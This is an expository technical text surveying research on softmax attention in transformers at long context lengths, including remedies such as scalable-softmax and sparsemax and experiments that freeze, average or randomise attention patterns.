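Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this loss of sharpness is unavoidable in a standard transformer whose inputs come from a finite set. The proof has two steps. The layers are continuous functions, and a weighted average never leaves the range of the things it averages, so the scores stay between fixed limits no matter how long the text is. If the highest and lowest scores in a row differ by at most D, then no weight can exceed

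```
e^D / n
```

For any fixed D, this limit on the attention one token can receive shrinks to zero as n grows. When Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the difference D averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. At the average, a query that can attend to all 4,000 tokens could give no token more than about 7% of its attention. At the upper end, the limit has almost no effect. Larger differences require larger query and key matrices, which they expect to encourage overfitting.

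They also trained a single head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering the softmax temperature whenever the entropy was high made the attention sharper, but raised accuracy only to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 and 14.0% on sets of 16,384. The method helped more when they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with it, improving results on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks.

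### Keeping attention sharp

One remedy is to let the scores grow with the length of the text. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by s · log n, where s is a learned number for each head. A margin of Δ then becomes s · Δ · log n, and the leading token's weight is

```
1 / (1 + (n − 1) · n^(−sΔ))
```

This weight approaches 1 as the text gets longer, provided Δ is greater than 1/s. With s = 0.43 and a margin of 5, the weight is 0.94 among 10 tokens and 0.99997 among 10,000. Nakanishi chose the logarithm after training a model with a separate learnable multiplier for each text length and finding that the multipliers followed a logarithmic curve. In a model with 162 million parameters trained on 1,024-token texts, the change kept the loss low in texts up to about ten times as long. The change also makes the head respond more strongly to interventions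 in long texts. Among 10,000 tokens the multiplier is about 4, so a patch that moves a score by 1 moves the softmax's input by about 4.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified model why log n can be the right rate. Each token has a score of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, and all scores are multiplied by γ · log n. As the text grows, attention becomes uniform if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), while each token comes to attend only to itself if γ is above that threshold. Tokens can usefully attend to a limited number of other tokens only when γ is near the threshold.

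The logarithm isn't always the best choice, however, because real scores are not tied. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, replace the single margin with a count of all competitors. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose scores are within t of the highest, including the top token itself. The critical multiplier is

```
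Λ = the largest value of log N(t) / t over all t > 0
```

Multiplying the scores by much less than Λ doesn't separate the leading tokens, while multiplying them by much more makes the row one-hot. If one token scores 5 higher than each of 9,999 others, Λ is log(10,000)/5 = 1.84. An ordinary softmax uses a multiplier of 1, which is below Λ, so the row is diffuse. With the same score gap but only 10 tokens in the row, Λ is 0.46 and the row is sharp.

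Tokens that score close to the top token can affect Λ more than the length of the text does. Suppose ten tokens score 1 below the top token and another 9,989 score 10 below it. Counting only the close tokens gives log(11)/1 = 2.4, while counting all of them gives log(10,000)/10 = 0.92. Λ is the larger value, 2.4, and would be the same without the 9,989 distant tokens.

Hayase and Karakida tested multipliers proportional to powers of log n. The best power was between 2 and 2.5 for Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training texts. In a model trained from scratch at the size of the smallest GPT-2, the learned multipliers fitted a power of 0.4 to 0.5. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise attributes the conflicting rules in earlier work to differences in how the competing scores are arranged.

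Another remedy is to replace the exponential. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses α-entmax, a family of functions that give a weight of exactly zero to every token whose score is at or below a threshold. The simplest member, sparsemax, subtracts the threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights sum to one. For the running example's scores of 2, 1 and 0, it gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, and adding more poorly matching tokens doesn't change these weights. A version of α-entmax that also rescales the scores according to the text's length reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens after training on texts of 64 tokens.

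Functions like sparsemax, which can give a token exactly zero weight, would also suit frozen patterns. In a two-token head with sparsemax, the first token gets all the weight whenever its margin over the second is at least 1. If the margin is 5, a shift of −1 changes neither weight, so the frozen pattern is exact. A shift of −6 makes the margin −1, which moves all the weight to the second token and makes the frozen pattern completely wrong.

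Differential attention, an architecture that subtracts one softmax pattern from another, probably doesn't solve the problem. *SEMA* (2025) argues that because both patterns disperse in long texts, their difference does too.

### Hard attention as an idealisation

Theories of what transformers can compute are simpler if they assume hard attention, where each head attends only to the token with the highest score. Softmax approaches hard attention as its temperature goes to zero. A hard attention pattern changes only when a different token gets the highest score, so freezing it would be exact for any intervention that doesn't change the top token.

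Real heads leave some weight on tokens other than the one they mainly attend to, and that remainder grows with the length of the text. They can also use intermediate weights, for example to average over a phrase or to control how much they write by shifting attention to and from a sink. A trained head may depend on the leftover weight. Veličković and colleagues argue that setting the temperature to zero in a trained model lowers its accuracy, because the right token sometimes doesn't have the highest score and a softmax head still reads part of that token's value.

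### Training a model to use fewer connections

Researchers can also change a model so that its attention is easier to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned existing models to read from as few tokens as possible. They gave every pair of a query and a key a gate that is either open or closed:

```
output = Σ_j G_j · A_j · v_j,   where G_j is 1 with probability σ(q · k_j) and otherwise 0
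```

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target. A penalty enforces this limit, growing when the loss is too high and shrinking when there is room to close more gates. Because the rest of the layer is unchanged, training can start from the original model's weights. A query may end up with no open gates, which an ordinary softmax doesn't allow.

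| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The increases in loss correspond to about 2% and 4% higher perplexity. OLMo largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks. The GPT-2 experiments used texts of only 64 tokens, and on average fewer than one connection per query remained.

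The resulting circuits were much smaller. To explain 90% of the behaviour on a task that involves copying a string of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and nine in the sparse one. Across all their tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2, built ten attribution graphs, and measured how much each head and query-key pair contributed to each edge. In the sparse model, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of an edge, and analyzing a graph took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt *The opposite of "large" is*, five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. Features for "opposite" and "large"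 influenced the keys of these heads, much as Kamath and colleagues had found for a similar prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These explanations describe the fine-tuned model, which may solve a task differently from the original. The smaller graphs also don't make frozen patterns more accurate under intervention, because a patch that changes a query or key can open or close a gate. Even if no gate changes, a patch can alter the head's output by changing the score of a token whose gate is closed. The analysis can skip such a token because its contribution through the value path is exactly zero, but the gates act after the softmax, so the token still adds to the denominator and lowers the weights of the tokens the head reads.

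## Heads whose pattern can be fixed for every input

A frozen pattern reproduces the output on the prompt it came from, but it may not do so on other prompts. The claim that one pattern works for a head on every prompt is much stronger. If it is true, A in the formula A · X · W_OV is a constant, and the head is linear across all prompts rather than only at one.

Researchers can test the stronger claim by giving a head the same pattern on every text and measuring how much worse the model gets. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token, while another attends to an earlier copy of the current token, which is at position 3 in one text and position 7 in another. If each head's pattern is fixed to its average over the two texts, the first head still attends to the right token, but the second splits its weight between positions 3 and 7, which is wrong for both texts.

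### Averaged patterns in encoder models

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022), Hassid, Peng and colleagues ran this test on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, older models that read a text in both directions. They averaged each head's pattern over the texts of a task and used that average for every text, without changing the models' weights. They then trained a small classifier on the models' internal vectors. Replacing every pattern lowered scores by 8% on average, while replacing half of them made little difference.

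The method, called PAPA, also compared the average patterns with removing attention altogether. For the smaller RoBERTa, the scores were

| Task | Ordinary patterns | Average patterns | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

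Fixed patterns are therefore useful, especially for finding names. Judging grammar depends much more on patterns that change with the text. Patterns averaged over an unrelated dataset worked almost as well as those averaged over the task's own data.

Stronger models lost more than weaker ones. Losses were also larger when the models predicted missing words, where log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 from around 2. Hassid and colleagues suspect that the models adapt less easily on this task because they were originally trained on it. In all these tests, the classifier learned from the altered vectors, so it could make up for some of the damage.

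### Selective Attention Freezing

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, use average patterns to make language models cheaper to train. They call their method Selective Attention Freezing, although its patterns come from many texts and not from one run. It has four steps:

1. Train the model normally for half of the planned updates.
2. Record every head's pattern on a sample of texts, and calculate its mean pattern Ā and its variance.
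3. Select the heads with the lowest variance, usually a quarter of all heads.
4. Give each selected head its mean pattern on every text, and finish training. The head's value and output matrices keep learning, but it no longer needs queries or keys.

The variance is the average squared difference between a head's pattern and its mean. For any fixed pattern P,

```
average of Σ (A_ij − P_ij)² = average of Σ (A_ij − Ā_ij)² + Σ (P_ij − Ā_ij)²
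```

The last term is zero when P equals Ā, so the mean is the best fixed pattern by this measure. The remaining error is the variance, up to a constant factor.

A full pattern for 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million weights below the causal mask. Li and colleagues instead store one preference α for each position and one preference ρ for each distance, and compute the weights from them:

```
P_ij = exp(α_j + ρ_(i−j)) / Σ_k exp(α_k + ρ_(i−k))
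```

This is a softmax whose scores do not depend on the words. A high α for the first position produces an attention sink, and a high ρ for a distance of 1 produces a head that attends to the previous token. Using this compact form instead of the full mean pattern changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

The table shows how much the method raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens:

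| Model | Text length | 25% of heads | 50% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 4,096 | 0.77% | 2.49% |
| 124 million parameters | 8,192 | 0.58% | 2.06% |
| 124 million parameters | 16,384 | 0.45% | 1.79% |
| 1 billion parameters | 8,192 | 0.51% | 2.03% |

The figures for the smaller model are averages over three training runs, and those for the larger one come from a single run. Doubling the share of replaced heads makes the drop in performance three to four times as large. Li and colleagues tested rates of up to 75% and recommend 25%. At that rate, later updates were about 6% faster in the first and last rows.

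### Is it the pattern that matters?

A head could pass the test because the model hardly needs it. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* reports that more than 12% of attention heads are inactive on average. Li and colleagues therefore ran controls on the smaller model, again with three training runs each:

| Change at the midpoint | 25% of heads | 50% of heads |
|---|---|---|
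| Mean patterns for the lowest-variance heads | 0.66% | 2.50% |
| Mean patterns for random heads in the same layers | 1.28% | 3.63% |
| Removing the lowest-variance heads | 0.81% | 3.03% |

When a quarter of the heads are replaced, choosing them at random nearly doubles the performance loss, so variance does help identify replaceable heads. But removing the heads selected by variance makes the loss only 0.14 percentage points larger than giving them their mean patterns does. In another comparison, random preferences for positions and distances raised perplexity by about 0.8%, compared with 0.66% for the mean patterns. The loss must therefore be small in large part because the model can work without a quarter of its heads, or with almost any pattern in them.

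The fixed heads did make a large difference in one test of recall. Li and colleagues trained several versions of the smaller model to look up values in a list of eight key-value pairs, then tested them on 64 pairs. The model with fixed patterns in a quarter of its heads answered 54% correctly, against 26% for ordinary attention and 27% to 29% for models with heads removed. It had no such advantage on longer texts with eight pairs. Fixing patterns in a model that had already learned the task gave no consistent benefit.

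### Low variance and diffuse attention

The selected heads are mostly in the early layers. They are more diffuse than the other heads in those layers, with a mean normalised entropy of 0.837 against 0.678. They give 19% of their attention to the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the others, and almost none to the first token. Most of them therefore seem to average over a wide stretch of text, unlike sinks or previous-token heads.

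The variance measure favours diffuse heads. For example, a sharp head might give two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in one text, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another. Its mean weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the squared differences from the mean add up to 0.32. A diffuse head might spread 75% of its attention evenly over the first 50 of 100 tokens and 25% evenly over the last 50 in one text, and do the reverse in another. Its squared differences add up to only 0.0025. The mean pattern misplaces 40% of the sharp head's attention and 25% of the diffuse head's, but the sharp head's variance is 128 times as large.

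Variance still helps predict the damage from replacing a head, even when entropy is known. When Li and colleagues replaced one head at a time, variance had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the immediate damage, and of 0.54 after they controlled for layer and entropy.

They also tried selecting heads by KL divergence, which compares distributions through the ratios of their weights. This raised the damage at 25% from 0.67% to 1.07%. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the heads chosen by variance did less damage than replacing those chosen by KL divergence, even though their patterns were further from their means in KL divergence. So how much a head's pattern changes does not fully determine how much damage replacing it does. This may be because changes in a diffuse head's weights often cancel out in its output, as happens when the changes are unrelated to what the tokens contribute.

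### What later training repairs

In one run at the midpoint, switching a quarter of the heads to their mean patterns raised perplexity by 5.1% at first. After the second half of training, the rise was only 0.67%. Another set of heads, chosen to disturb the residual stream as little as possible, cost less at first (4.1%) but more in the end (0.79%). The final cost also depends on how much training remains:

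| Training completed before replacement | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 0.66% |
| 75% | 0.94% |
| 100% | 8.17% |

After the replacement, the other heads and the MLP layers can take over work the selected heads used to do, and the selected heads can learn different values. The 0.66% therefore measures how well a model can learn to work with fixed patterns. The 8.17% is more relevant to a researcher who wants to explain an existing model, because it measures how much that model relied on patterns that depend on the text.

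Qwen3-4B, which received no further training, shows the same dependence. Replacing the patterns in 10% of its heads with average patterns lowered mean accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points. The loss was 1.79 points at 20% and 4.79 points at 30%. At 30%, accuracy fell most on yes-or-no questions, from 84.5% to 73.1%.

### Replacing a few heads in unmodified models

Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, looked for heads whose average pattern depends only on the distance between tokens. Thornton calls these positional heads and replaced their patterns with the closest distance-only pattern, without retraining. For comparison, the paper also replaced the same number of content heads, whose average patterns fit this form worst. The changes in perplexity were

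| Replacement | DistilGPT-2 (5 heads) | GPT-2 Small (7) | GPT-2 Medium (4) | GPT-2 Large (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional heads, distance-only pattern | +1.7% | +2.5% | 0.0% | −0.3% |
| Content heads, own average pattern | +1.5% | −0.2% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| Content heads, equal weights | +44.4% | +88.9% | +1.5% | +5.4% |

In GPT-2 Small, one borderline head caused 2.2 percentage points of the 2.5% rise. In Gemma-2-2B, giving ten positional heads attention patterns that depend only on the distance between tokens left perplexity almost unchanged, but doing the same to ten content heads raised it by 12.8%.

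The second row is the most surprising, because fixing the patterns of content heads does about as little harm as fixing those of positional heads, provided each content head is given its own average pattern. But each experiment changed at most 7% of a model's heads and measured perplexity on only a few texts. Average perplexity can also rise only slightly when a fixed head matters in rare situations.

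Heads 1 and 5 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small illustrate this risk. Thornton classifies both as positional, although they attend to earlier copies of the current token. The average patterns came from only 64 tokens of each text, where many tokens have no earlier copy. When there is no earlier copy, such a head would probably attend to the current token, which always matches, so its average would look purely positional. Fixing that pattern would do little harm on short, ordinary texts but would stop the head from finding repeated words.

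### Random query and key weights

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested how much a transformer gains from learning its query and key matrices. In their Frozen-QK variant, these matrices keep their random initial values while the rest of the model is trained. The attention patterns still depend on the input. Although W_QK is random in the score x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ, the model can learn to write vectors into the residual stream that produce useful scores with it.

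A second variant, MixiT, fixes the pattern itself. Each head mixes positions with the same random matrix for every text, and some of the mixing weights can be negative. Comparing it with Frozen-QK gives a rough idea of how much a task depends on patterns that respond to the text:

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated induction | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
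| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Memorising random pairs, bits per parameter | 2.98 | 2.25 | 2.18 |
| Log perplexity on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Log perplexity on educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Repeated induction chains several lookups. In "adcada", the token after the previous "a" is "d", and the token after the previous "d" is "c". Frozen-QK solves this task and retrieval almost as well as the standard model. On a retrieval example, Dong and colleagues found a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and a second-layer head that attends to the right answer. These are the two parts of an induction circuit, and they formed even though the query and key matrices were not trained.

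MixiT fails at retrieval because the answer can be anywhere in the list, and a fixed pattern gives each position the same weight whatever the query is. Nearly all the difficulty of this task is in forming the pattern. The addition, bracket and sentiment tasks don't require searching for the position of an answer, so the MLP layers can learn to use whatever mixture of tokens they receive.

Language modelling falls in between. On the web text, Frozen-QK's perplexity is about 12% higher than the standard model's, while MixiT's is 2.8 times as high. MixiT probably overstates the loss from fixing patterns, since its patterns are random and Li and colleagues found that averaged patterns work better. Li and colleagues' models also kept ordinary attention in at least a quarter of the heads, and those heads could still search the text.

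The success of Frozen-QK suggests that the layers that write to the residual stream can shape much of an attention pattern before the queries and keys are computed. But Dong and colleagues trained every variant from scratch, so the rest of the model could adapt to the random matrices. Replacing a trained model's query and key matrices with random ones would probably ruin its attention patterns, because its residual stream developed alongside the original matrices.
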